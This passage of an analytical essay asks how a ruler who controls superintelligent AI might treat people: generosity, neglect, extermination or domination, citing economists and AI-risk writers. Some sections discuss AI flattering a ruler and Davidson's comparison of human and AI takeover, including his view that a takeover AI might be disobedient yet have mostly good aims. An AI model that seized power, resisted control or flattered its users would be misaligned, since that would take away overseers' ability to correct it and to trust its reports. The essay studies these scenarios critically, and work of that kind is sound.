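A ruler might also prefer not to hear the truth. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, as cousin_it points out, so they will want AI that flatters them too. Herd replies that AI able to invent new strategies and weapons must be good at telling truth from fantasy, so it would be unlikely to flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, and would remember asking. Herd concedes, though, that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask for flattery anyway.

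The main historical objection from cousin_it is that rulers have usually treated people worse as the difference in power grew, so a ruler with absolute power would be the worst of all. But rulers with the greatest power over people have often also had the most to take from them. Leopold, for example, treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, but he also used forced Congolese labour to supply his rubber. Either his greater power over the Congolese or what he gained from them could explain the difference. To separate the two explanations, one would need examples of rulers with enormous power over people who had nothing worth taking. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that long-serving leaders used more torture even though they faced fewer coups. This gives cousin_it some support, but those leaders still had rivals to fear.

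A reader of Herd's essay made a different objection, comparing its argument to the claim that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". The reader argued that someone who hurts others whenever he can profit by it is evil, and that explaining the profit does not excuse him. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter, because the ruler's AI could outproduce everyone else. This addresses harm done for money, but some of the reader's examples involve harm done for pleasure, and AI would not remove that motive. If a ruler is willing to hurt people for small gains, his subjects are safe only when he has nothing to gain by it.

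### The price of generosity

*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* illustrates how cheap generosity could become. Suppose American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to people in other countries. Their wealth would have to double 16 times, a roughly 70,000-fold increase, before that 1% could provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. This would take about 375 years at an ordinary growth rate of 3% a year, but only eight years if AI made wealth double every six months. Wealth here means the power to buy what people need, so the billionaires would have to wait longer if something essential, such as land, stayed scarce.

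Someone who could easily give something up may still have no reason to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) makes this point about AI that does not care about people in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so AI that wanted to collect sunlight would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares asking for that share to asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire then worth $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need to want to give it. If he gave $77 each to causes chosen at random, he would run out of money after a little over two billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

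A human ruler probably cares about people at least a little, but he may not give them more as he gets richer. Suppose two rulers each control $100 trillion, roughly the world's yearly output, and each gives away 0.1% of it, or $12.50 for each of eight billion subjects. Both care less about each further dollar they give away. The first also cares less about each further dollar he spends on his own projects, so he keeps giving away 0.1% as his wealth grows. The second values each new palace as much as the one before. Once he has given away $100 billion, he would rather build palaces than give more. If both become 70,000 times richer, the first gives each subject $875,000, while the second still gives $12.50.

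Abundance would therefore make a big difference to how people live only if the ruler's other wants can be satisfied. Herd thinks they can, since one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone. That seems right for wants like palaces and yachts, but it is less clear for a ruler who wants to spread a religion or a favourite kind of life across as much of space as possible, because he could always use more resources.

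The ruler also might not spend his spare resources on the people who already exist. cousin_it argues that a ruler rich enough to support his favourite creatures could design new ones he liked better, or keep some of the existing people and discard the rest. To protect his subjects, he would have to care about them in particular, not just like happy beings in general. In an earlier discussion, cousin_it also pointed out that abundance would make it as easy for a powerful man to indulge an urge to lord it over people as an urge to be charitable.

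### How much goodwill is enough

Herd calls people "basically good" if they wish others good more than they wish them harm. He thinks this is true of the great majority, including most people classed as psychopaths. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people wish harm to most others, though he expects a larger share among the powerful. A basically good person may do very little for strangers in ordinary life, because helping takes money and effort. A ruler could tell his AI to make people's lives better, so Herd thinks even a slight preference for others' good would be enough.

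As evidence that powerful people have goodwill, Herd says that they usually care for their children and pets, give to charity and seldom torment individuals. This is weak evidence about how they would treat strangers, since people who love their pets can still be indifferent to a famine. People can also wish most of humanity well while hating a particular group. Herd acknowledges that people are very good at holding grudges, but doubts that they would hold them for centuries.

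A ruler might also seek control out of goodwill. Someone who wanted the best for everyone might still have a religion or ideology, and cousin_it notes that he would be free to impose it. He might try to "cure" gay people, or to remake human character as the Soviet Communists hoped to. Herd expects basically good people to allow free speech and thought, because controlling what others think seems obviously evil, but inquisitors who believed they were saving souls would have disagreed.

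Even vanity could lead a ruler to control people. When a reader asked whether a dictator would want to shape culture so that people kept a high opinion of him, Herd answered that the simplest way to be popular is to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could have his AI force everyone to admire him, which need not do them much harm, though forced admiration might not satisfy a wish for real approval. He also joked that people might have to celebrate a weekly holiday in the ruler's honour for a decade or a millennium. People under such a regime could be rich and contented but still under totalitarian control. So even if Herd is right that most secure rulers would treat people well, those rulers might not leave people free.

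Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one person gains control of superintelligence and can keep it as long as he likes. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain such control. He gives little probability to anything in between because he doubts that a ruler would choose a dull or pointless future and never change his mind. Herd says he is very uncertain and found almost no other close analysis of the question. Others may have discussed it in private. A commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, an earlier LessWrong post, recalls that it was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing extreme suffering.

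Whether odds like Herd's are acceptable depends on how bad the worst outcome is. With a 5% chance of disaster and a 95% chance of success, the gamble has a negative expected value if the disaster is more than 19 times as bad as the success is good. With a 10% chance of disaster, the threshold is nine times, and with a 1% chance, it is 99 times. A ruler with advanced technology might be able to make people suffer far more, and for far longer, than any past tyrant could, so even a ratio above 99 is conceivable.

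Habryka is also optimistic, but his claim is about rulers' coherent extrapolated volition (the "CEV" in his title), which is what they would want after much more knowledge, time and reflection. He is more than 90% confident that Putin's extrapolated values would produce a good future, and puts the chance that Putin has an active preference for torture at about 3%. He allows that a ruler might have a few thousand personal enemies tortured forever, but thinks the good in the rest of the future would outweigh this, since very few rulers would go on to create trillions of new victims. One commenter disagreed, saying he would prefer no future at all to a paradise in which one person was tortured for as long as physically possible.

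Another objected that Putin would probably never do the thinking. Habryka finds it hard to imagine that a man who understood the value of intelligence would refuse to become wiser over centuries. But he accepts that if Putin gained such power, the result would probably be much less thoughtful than the one he describes, and says his argument does not cover those cases. A real ruler's subjects would have to live with the orders he actually gave, at least until he had done his thinking.

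### Would AI rule people better?

The AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that a secure ruler would have less reason to be cruel, but he is much less optimistic about the kind of person who would seize power. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with AI systems that take it over for themselves.

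He thinks that, by human moral standards, the AI systems of 2025 behaved better on average than people do, because they were more patient, honest and unselfish. Selfishness gave our ancestors an evolutionary advantage whenever they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from it. AI developers, by contrast, try to reward only good behaviour and can watch their systems far more closely than a society can watch its members.

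But an average AI system or an average person might never seize power. Davidson therefore asks what a takeover would reveal about whoever carried it out. If AI took over, its training must have gone badly wrong. But he thinks its developers might have failed to make it accept human control and still have given it mostly good aims. A takeover would then be strong evidence that the AI was disobedient but only moderate evidence that its aims were bad.

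A person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. Davidson points out that such people often treat others badly because it serves their other aims, and that a world leader with highly advanced technology would have less need to do so. Such a leader might therefore behave better once his power was secure. Davidson was firmer in an earlier version of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, saying that this pushes towards a better long-run outcome than the person's selfishness would suggest. However, the argument does not cover mistreatment driven by sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in AI than in people.

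Davidson also sees reason to worry about AI rule, because future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as programming, in which developers reward success and pay less attention to kindness. Systems trained this way might use the future for something people would find worthless. Overall, he still leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse, while Habryka would much rather trust even Putin's extrapolated values than those of AI left to itself. Both think power makes some cruelty unnecessary, but they disagree about AI because Habryka expects its aims to end up far from anything people care about, whereas Davidson expects them to remain recognisable and broadly good.

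### Several rulers at once

If several people controlled powerful AI instead of one, cousin_it expects them to keep competing economically or militarily. Anything they spent on ordinary people would leave them less for that competition, so the rulers who cared least about ordinary people would tend to win. He also thinks such a world would never reach abundance, because rivals can use up any amount of wealth competing with each other, and any who refuse to do so will lose.

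Herd answers that intense competition would probably be brief. He argues that rulers cannot spend everything on weapons forever without using them, and he expects the situation to stabilize somehow. Even if it did not stabilize, he says, 1% of a vastly larger economy would make people better off than ever. He agrees that rivalry brings out the worst in rulers, which is why he wants control of the most advanced AI to start in as few hands as possible.

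Whether a ruler can afford that 1% depends largely on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two rivals earn the same rate of return, but one gives away 1% of his wealth each year. He will be about 10% poorer than his rival after ten years and 63% poorer after a century. He could probably survive the first gap, but he might lose his throne because of the second. If cousin_it is right that competition never ends, none of these rulers is secure, and the case for expecting a secure ruler to treat people well does not apply to them.

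Sharing power among more people may help everyone else if those people can make binding agreements. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that people who share power can gain by jointly funding aims they share. Suppose each of 1,000 powerful people values a dollar spent on his own monument at a dollar, and a dollar spent on ending poverty at one cent. Acting alone, each would build his monument. But if they all agree to spend a dollar each on ending poverty, each gets $10 of value for the dollar he gives up. A single ruler with the same slight goodwill has nobody to bargain with, so he builds the monument.

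Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives another reason to prefer more powerholders, using a simple model of who gets the distant resources of space. In the model, a few powerful people, called bodhisattvas, want to fill the universe with flourishing societies. A few rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, and the two groups share them in proportion to their numbers. In one version of the model, one person in 10,000 belongs to each group. With one ruler chosen at random, the expected share going to flourishing societies is then 0.01%. With 1,000 rulers it is about 9%, and with 10,000 it is about 43%, close to the maximum of 50%. This counts against Herd's preference for as few rulers as possible, but only if the powerful divide the resources peacefully, and cousin_it doubts they would.

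## The view that rulers would neglect or remove people they do not need

Rulers rich enough to provide easily for their subjects might still ignore them. Past rulers fed, taught, policed and drilled people because they wanted their crops, taxes and military service. If machines supplied the food, revenue and military force, rulers might have no reason to help people or control them. On this view, people who forecast centuries of surveillance overestimate how much the powerful will care what ordinary people do. Rulers are more likely to neglect a population they do not need, or to remove it if it gets in their way.

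### Force and the value of labour

For most of history, employers got much of their labour by force or the threat of it. Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) models when this is profitable. An employer meets a worker and decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for armed guards, confiscated papers, friendly courts and anything else that makes a job hard to refuse. He also offers a wage, which he pays only if the work succeeds. A worker who refuses gets *ū*, the value of her best alternative, minus *g*, the harm the guns do her as she leaves. If she accepts, she chooses her effort *a*, which equals the probability of success. Success gives the employer *x* units of output, which he sells at a price *P*.

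Guns save the employer money on wages. Each extra unit of *g* makes refusal one unit worse for the worker, so he can pay her one unit less when she succeeds. He therefore buys guns until

*χ*′(*g*) = *a*/*η*,

where *ηχ*(*g*) is what the guns cost him, and *η* is higher where the law or the available technology makes force expensive. Suppose a threat lets him cut the wage for a successful day by a dollar. If the worker succeeds nine days in ten, the threat saves him 90 cents a day on average, but if she succeeds one day in ten, it saves him only 10 cents. Employers in the model use more force when output is more valuable, and less when guns cost more or workers have better alternatives.

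Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the work is worth more than the worker's alternative, so their results do not cover worthless labour. But if the labour is worthless (*Px* is zero), the employer gains nothing by hiring anyone and wastes any money he spends on guns. For example, a plantation owner whose machines picked all the cotton would stop paying overseers.

AI could make coercion worse before it reached that point. If machines took over most office work but the economy still needed people to lay cables and repair robots, former office workers would have few other ways to earn a living. The model predicts that employers would use more force on people with worse alternatives. Alternatives may also help explain what happened to serfdom when Europe's population fell in the late Middle Ages and afterwards, making labour scarce. One theory is that serfdom declined in the west because serfs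 could find better opportunities, especially in towns. In the east, forced labour became more common. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think scarcity there probably raised the price of farm produce more than it improved the serfs' alternatives.

The model covers only the use of force to make people work. A ruler who fears a revolt or a homemade plague has reasons to watch people even if they produce nothing.

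### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply similar reasoning to governments and companies. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because those people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government that builds schools and roads gets some of the money back when its citizens earn more. If AI did all the work, the government would depend on taxes from AI companies and get no return on educating anyone.

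The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to develop other industries, and they still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries.

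A common reply is that some jobs will survive because customers want a human to do them, just as most parents would probably prefer a human teacher. Drago and Laine answer that a government with no need for educated workers would have no reason to fund schools. The owners of AI would not need the public as customers either, because they could trade land, energy and robots among themselves and use them for their own projects, such as colonising Mars.

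Like cousin_it, they expect rivalry to discourage generosity. A ruler without rivals would not have that reason to be ungenerous, but he would also lack the main reasons they give for generosity, because his subjects would bring him no revenue and could not threaten him.

### Neglect that nobody planned

People could also lose their influence without any ruler deciding to neglect them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people's interests largely because they depend on people. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If each firm and ministry replaced people with AI to keep up with its competitors, institutions would have less and less reason to respond to what people want.

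In a mild version of this process, people might become richer while losing their say over what the economy produced or what the government did. In the worst version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them unable to afford necessities even though the economy was booming.

Kulveit and colleagues think a state could neglect its citizens and still control them. A state that did not need its citizens might treat them as threats or inconveniences to manage, and they might end up in "a novel form of totalitarian system". Automated police could stop protests before they began. A government may therefore stop funding schools but still want to monitor whom people meet.

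This argument depends heavily on competition, so it applies less well to a single ruler with no rivals. If he noticed that his machines were taking land his subjects needed, he could order the machines to stop. The process might also break down before anyone became that secure. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts in which AI risk builds gradually, points out that these accounts assume technology will advance without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment led to riots or bankrupted governments, AI development might stall while the powerful still needed workers and soldiers.

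### What oil rulers did with people they did not need

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from oil or other resources, are the nearest existing test of the neglect view. Their rulers can pay for a palace and an army without taxing anyone, and many need few of their own citizens as workers.

Some of these countries are generous to their citizens. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But Norway was a stable democracy with an efficient civil service when it found oil, so its citizens already had the power to demand a share. The monarchies of the Arab Gulf are a better guide to what autocrats do. Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that all the Gulf regimes with abundant resources and scarce labour built generous welfare systems.

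Other autocrats have done very little for their people with similar money. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and between 1995 and 2014 each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Sultan Qaboos, who ruled Oman from 1970 until he died in 2020, rapidly expanded public services. Teodoro Obiang took power in Equatorial Guinea in 1979, and his small circle has kept the oil money for itself.

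| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | Regional average, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to rulers' fear of rebellion. Oman faced a left-wing rebellion in its southern region of Dhofar from the 1960s to the mid-1970s, and its rulers used welfare to win people over. To test whether this held more widely, Eibl and Hertog compared countries that faced subversion with estimates of how those countries would have developed without it. *From Rents to Welfare* reports that subversion appeared to improve welfare only in oil-rich countries where the rebels wanted to take over the central government.

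This is compatible with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's finding that oil-rich governments under threat tend to become more authoritarian, because a ruler can build clinics and ban meetings at the same time, as Gulf monarchs generally have.

If fear made these rulers generous, a ruler with nothing to fear might behave more like Obiang. Drago and Laine expect this. They doubt that threats of revolt would protect people from a state with AI, because it could detect nearly all such threats and defeat any uprising with drones. They add that a regime that gives in can return to repression later. But Oman kept expanding its services for decades after the Dhofar rebellion ended. Qaboos may have feared another revolt, but he may also have grown proud of the results or found it easier to keep paying than to stop.

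The treatment of foreign workers in the Gulf also complicates the neglect view. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, which several governments have loosened, a migrant's right to stay depends on his employer, and he may be unable to change jobs without permission. The rulers treat these workers, whom they need, much worse than the citizens they could largely do without. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model would predict this, since migrants do valuable work and have poor alternatives. The Gulf case also suggests that being needed gives people little protection unless they can leave, vote or make trouble.

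Equatorial Guinea fits the neglect view better, but it does not support the prediction that neglect will replace control. Most of its people live in abject poverty, and the security services are the only part of the state that has developed much. President Obiang neglects people's health but pays to keep them from overthrowing him. He also has not tried to get rid of the population, though he has little economic use for most of it.

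### From neglect to removal

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how neglect could end in extermination. He imagines a wealthy family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays taxes and uses the profits to hire cooks and gardeners. With advanced AI, it could use the factory to make robots that would grow its food and clean its house. The family would then have nothing to sell, so there would be no transactions to tax, and it would hardly ever deal with people outside its own class. Unlike a feudal lord, who needed his steward, blacksmith and peasants, the new elite would need nobody, and Carvalho writes that it "might see no reason for the masses to exist".

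Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, and proposes ways to prevent it. His argument doesn't explain why rulers with no reason to keep people would want to kill them. A family that had withdrawn behind its walls could let everyone else farm the land outside. It would want them dead only if it feared them or wanted something they were using.

The writer Peter Frase sees scarcity as the reason rulers might remove people they do not need. His book *Four Futures* (2016) imagines automated societies that are either equal or hierarchical and have either plentiful or scarce resources. In a hierarchical society with plentiful resources, the few people who own the technology charge everyone else for using it. If resources are scarce and the rich no longer need workers, Frase fears "exterminism", in which the rich get rid of the people they would otherwise have to share with.

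Abundance would make this motive much weaker, except for a ruler who wanted to cover the planet in solar panels and computers, because he would want the land used for farming.

### The costs of removal and control

A ruler pays to control a population every year but would pay to remove it only once. In the earlier example, where AI has multiplied the economy a hundredfold, output is 100,000 a year, policing costs 20 and keeping people comfortable costs 100. If the ruler discounts the future at 3% a year, avoiding both costs forever is worth 4,000 to him. If he discounts it at only 0.1% a year, it is worth 120,000, more than a year's output. A very patient ruler could therefore come out ahead financially even if the killing campaign were far more expensive.

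Still, he would save only 0.12% of his wealth at either discount rate, because a patient ruler also values all his future output more. Someone who disliked mass murder even slightly might not think the saving worth it. He could also save most of the money by no longer paying for people's comfort, without killing anyone. Removing people rather than leaving them alone would gain him only the resources they use and freedom from any danger they pose.

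Trying to remove a population is also dangerous, because people who expect to die have little to lose by fighting. Subjects under ordinary control might have a 0.001% chance of overthrowing the ruler each year, or about 1% over a thousand years. An extermination campaign with a 2% chance of bringing him down would then be twice as risky as leaving them alive for that long. Over ten thousand years, however, the risk from leaving them alive would rise to nearly 10%, and killing them would be safer. A ruler might hope to avoid resistance by acting in secret, striking everywhere at once or letting numbers fall through lower birth rates. But in a population of eight billion, he would still face 8,000 attackers if one person in a million found out and could build a weapon.

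If a ruler exterminated his own population, foreign leaders might also attack him before he grew stronger, because they would have reason to doubt that he would spare their people. But governments have rarely gone to war only to stop a massacre in another country. Vietnam ended Khmer Rouge rule in Cambodia in 1979, but Khmer Rouge attacks on Vietnamese territory had already given it a reason to invade. A ruler of the whole world would have no foreign powers to worry about.

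The ruler's own reluctance could matter more. He can let people go hungry by never thinking about them, but he has to decide to kill them. Many people who would never order a killing ignore distant famines. With obedient machines, he would not have to find soldiers willing to carry out the order or live among people who knew what he had done, but he would still have to give the order.

Killing people is also irreversible, whereas a ruler who keeps them alive can still remove them later. If he is at all unsure whether he will want them in a century, and keeping them alive takes almost none of his resources, he has reason to wait. This reasoning would not persuade a ruler who thought his subjects were becoming more dangerous every year.

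### What could make people worth keeping

People might still be useful to a ruler as an audience. Someone who wants admiration may get little satisfaction from machines he has ordered to admire him, and high status may feel empty with nobody below him. But a ruler does not need eight billion people for this, since a city of a million could be a large enough audience. A ruler who kept people for this reason might also want to control them, because they might otherwise stop applauding.

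Being wanted can also expose people to coercion. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer uses the most force when he values what a worker does and the worker has nowhere else to go. If rulers valued human servants, performers or sexual partners because they were human, they would again have a reason to coerce them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an estimate by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, that more than 12.3 million people worldwide were in forced labour and that 14% of them were forced sex workers. Machines might replace forced farm workers but not people whose abusers want a human victim.

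Loyalty to family or nation would protect some people much better than others. A ruler who spared his friends would probably also have to spare some of the people they cared about. If he had 150 friends and relatives, and each of them had another 150 with no overlap, he would protect 22,650 people by sparing both groups. A few more steps would cover most of humanity. But he could stop at any point, since he would not need his friends' support. A ruler devoted to his nation might feel no duty to anyone outside it. Gulf rulers, for example, give citizens benefits that they deny to migrants who have lived in the country for decades.

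A ruler might also keep some people who could grow food and repair power stations in case his machines failed. He would have to keep them trained, and perhaps trust them with tools, which would conflict with any wish to keep them harmless.

A ruler's moral restraint could protect everyone, whether or not they were useful, entertaining or related to him. Very little restraint may be enough to stop him from killing people who cost him almost nothing. Keeping them healthy and educated takes more, because he has to remember them and keep spending money on them.

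### People who produce nothing today

Societies already keep alive many people who produce nothing the powerful need. Governments support people who have never been able to work and feed prisoners serving life sentences. This is some reason to think that ordinary decency would survive even if the powerful no longer needed human labour.

A sceptic would reply that these people are alive because others still have power. Pensioners vote, and so do the families of people who cannot work. Workers support unemployment benefits partly because they may need them one day, and governments that depend on workers and soldiers cannot easily ignore them. If AI made all those people unnecessary too, nobody would have the leverage to protect anyone else. Prisoners are harder to explain this way, since many cannot vote and most voters have little sympathy for them, but the governments that decide to feed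 them still answer to the public.

Nazi Germany shows what can happen when a ruler regards helpless people as a burden and voters cannot remove him. In 1940 and 1941, his officials gassed about 70,000 patients from psychiatric hospitals and care homes. Relatives and churchmen protested, and in August 1941 Hitler ordered a halt to the gassings, although doctors and nurses went on killing patients by other means. The protests had some effect because Hitler needed public support during the war, but a ruler who was secure without it could ignore such protests.

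Foreign aid is better evidence of goodwill, because the people who receive it cannot vote in the countries that give it. Rich countries usually give well under 1% of their national income, and part of this serves their own trade or diplomacy. Even so, in the earlier example a ruler could keep everyone comfortable with as little as a thousandth of his output. But these governments answer to voters, some of whom want them to give aid, while a ruler without voters would have to want to give it himself.

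## The view that domination is wanted for its own sake

A ruler who needs nothing from his subjects may still want to control them because he enjoys it. The best-known statement of this motive comes from O'Brien, a senior member of the ruling Party in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949). While torturing Winston Smith, a minor official, O'Brien asks him why the Party wants power. When Winston guesses that it rules people for their own good, O'Brien punishes him with a jolt of pain and tells him that the Party wants power entirely for its own sake. He says the Nazis and the Russian Communists used much the same methods but never had the courage to recognise their own motives.

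O'Brien also has an argument for cruelty. A master can be sure that a man is obeying the master's will, and not his own, only when obeying hurts the man. By this reasoning, the Party would have little use for a population that was contented or had no will of its own to break. It would keep looking for people to crush even once it was secure.

Orwell's O'Brien is fictional, so he shows only that we can imagine such a ruler. Adam Smith attributed a milder form of the motive to ordinary slave-owners. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he argues that slaves cost more than free workers in the end, because a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. Smith says owners kept slaves anyway because a man's pride "makes him love to domineer", and he hates having to persuade people he considers beneath him.

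Smith adds that owners indulged this pride only where they could afford it. Sugar and tobacco brought in enough money to cover the extra cost of slaves, but corn did not, so free men did most of the work in the English colonies that mainly grew corn. If he is right, domination is partly a luxury, and a ruler could afford a great deal of it if his machines made him vastly richer than any sugar planter. But his premise that slaves cost more than free workers is disputed. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in 1974 that slave plantations in the American South were efficient and profitable. If so, greed explains why their owners kept slaves, as it does in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, and pride may have mattered little.

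### Five motives and the regimes they would produce

Enjoying command is only one motive that could make a ruler want control for its own sake. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) ask what cruel or callous people might do with advanced technology. They add sadism to the "dark triad" that Davidson expects in a person who seizes power. Narcissists overrate their own importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are bold and impulsive, and feel little empathy or guilt. Sadists enjoy other people's pain.

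These traits tend to occur together, but they would affect a secure ruler differently. Sadism gives him a reason to hurt people, and narcissism a reason to want an audience. Psychopathy mostly removes the feelings that would stop him from hurting people when he had some other reason to, so a psychopath who already had everything he wanted might take no interest in his subjects.

The evidence of sadism in past dictators mostly concerns people they singled out. After the 1944 attempt on his life, Hitler ordered his men to hang the plotters with piano wire and film their deaths. According to Albert Speer, his armaments minister, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann also cite a biography, much criticised by historians of China, in which Mao enjoys watching torture. If a ruler had to see his victims suffer to enjoy it, and watched one an hour for eight hours a day,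 he would see about 2,900 a year out of a population of billions. He could leave everyone else alone, though nobody would know who was next. If he could enjoy merely knowing that people were suffering, his time would not limit the number of victims.

A ruler who wanted revenge might also run out of targets once he had imprisoned everyone who had wronged him. But he could decide that their families or their whole nation shared the guilt, and if he could extend life or upload minds, he could punish the original offenders forever. If he also wanted to punish people for insulting him in private, he would have a reason to monitor everyone's conversations.

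A ruler who wants admiration has more use for a large population. Althaus and Baumann note that Hitler, Mao, Stalin and most other dictators spent enormous resources on personality cults. This partly reflects narcissism, though a cult can also help a ruler stay in power. A secure ruler who wanted worship would censor mockery, write himself into schoolbooks and hold parades. He might prefer his subjects cheerful, but caring what they thought of him would give him a reason to control their beliefs that a ruler concerned only with safety would lack.

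A household could satisfy the love of command that Smith describes. His planter wants to give orders to the people who work for him and has no evident wish to command strangers. A ruler like him might need only a large staff and a frightened court. Wintrobe's totalitarian wants as much power over the population as he can get, so he would want to direct everyone. He would not need to make them miserable unless he also believed, like O'Brien, that obedience counts only when it is painful.

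Ideology is the motive most likely to make a ruler want control of everyone for centuries, because an ideological cause applies to people he will never meet. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, by Althaus and co-authors, describes fanatics as people who are certain they possess the truth, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Such people need not be selfish or enjoy cruelty, and many are willing to die for the cause. But people who believe that a large part of humanity is irredeemably evil will find it wrong to give everyone political rights and personal liberty. Fanatics also tend to think on a grand scale. Hitler wanted a thousand-year Reich, and the Islamic State (ISIS) planned a worldwide caliphate.

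Althaus and his co-authors attribute 174 million deaths from mass violence since 1800 to fanatics, or 69% of the total, and find that nearly four-fifths of those deaths occurred under totalitarian regimes. A dictator may adopt an ideology to justify control he wants for other reasons, so this overlap alone does not show that fanaticism caused totalitarian rule. They reply that Hitler, Lenin and Mao held their violent convictions long before they took power. Hitler, for example, published his in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade earlier. Althaus and his co-authors say they are not historians and remain unsure about many of their classifications.

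Ideology and personality are hard to separate. Althaus and Baumann think extreme ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of leaders. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm. They also warn that historians may look harder for dark traits in leaders who did great damage and overlook them in those who did more good.

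### Cheap kindness and cheap cruelty

As cousin_it pointed out, if AI makes kindness cheap, it does the same for cruelty. In the earlier example, output rises from 1,000 to 100,000, while comfort for everyone still costs 100 and policing 20. Suppose the ruler is willing to spend 1% of output on charity and 0.1% on domination. Before the growth, he spends 10 on charity, a tenth of the cost of comfort for all, and 1 on domination, a twentieth of the cost of policing. After it, he has 1,000 for charity and 100 for domination, enough to pay for everyone's comfort ten times over and policing five times over.

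This ruler would spend ten times as much on charity as on domination, but he can now afford all he wants of both. The outcome therefore depends on which desire he follows when the two conflict over how to treat the same people, and often they will not conflict. He can give everyone a house, a doctor and plenty to eat, and also make them kneel whenever his car goes by. His goodwill will stop him only if it includes wanting people to be free, or at least not humiliated.

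This weakens Herd's argument that a slight preference for others' good would be enough. A ruler may wish people much more good than harm and still want them to obey him, and a rich ruler does not have to give up one wish for the other. Where the two conflict, he might dominate some people and leave the rest alone. If dominating a thousand courtiers satisfied him, his desire for command might never affect billions of others. The argument also does not show how many rulers have this desire, only that the expense would no longer deter those who do.

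Status stays scarce however rich a society becomes, because one person can move up a ranking only if someone else moves down. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Althaus agreed that competition for status could become more common as other things become less scarce. A single secure ruler has already won that competition, though he might still want to widen the gap between himself and everyone else. Several rulers might compete over who had the most subjects or the most obedient ones.

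If there were several rulers, the kinder ones could try to pay the others to treat their subjects better. Althaus discusses such bargains in the comments on *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. A selfish ruler who mistreats his workers because it saves him a million dollars a year would stop if someone paid him two million. A ruler who wants his workers to suffer would also want compensation for giving up their suffering, so he would be much harder to buy off. A single ruler of the whole world could not be bought off, because nobody would have anything to offer him.

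### Would the victims be few?

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that even a cruel ruler would probably do more good than harm, partly because hatred usually has few targets. A ruler who hated someone called Bob might torture him forever, but Habryka thinks hardly anyone would make trillions of copies of Bob to torture.

Kaj Sotala, who commented on the post, could imagine two kinds of people who would do this. One would do it as a joke, because it was the most pointlessly evil thing anybody could do. Sotala compares him to people who post flashing images on epilepsy forums to trigger seizures. The other hates Bob obsessively. Once Bob is suffering as much as one mind can, the only way to hurt him more is to make another Bob. Each copy relieves the urge for a moment, so the ruler keeps making more. Habryka sees this as a malfunction that few people would endorse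 if they thought about it. That may be true, but a ruler can act on an obsession without asking whether he endorses it.

A belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer could produce far more victims than a personal grudge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* draws on a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. They made up between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and between 19% and 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

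One per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than the thousands of enemies Habryka has in mind. The survey is limited evidence of what anyone would do with power, because the samples averaged only about 180 people per country and ticking a box has no consequences. Most respondents have probably never imagined being able to build a hell, and some might be horrified if they could. But the idea has had serious defenders, including the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that the blessed in heaven would rejoice in the punishment of the wicked.

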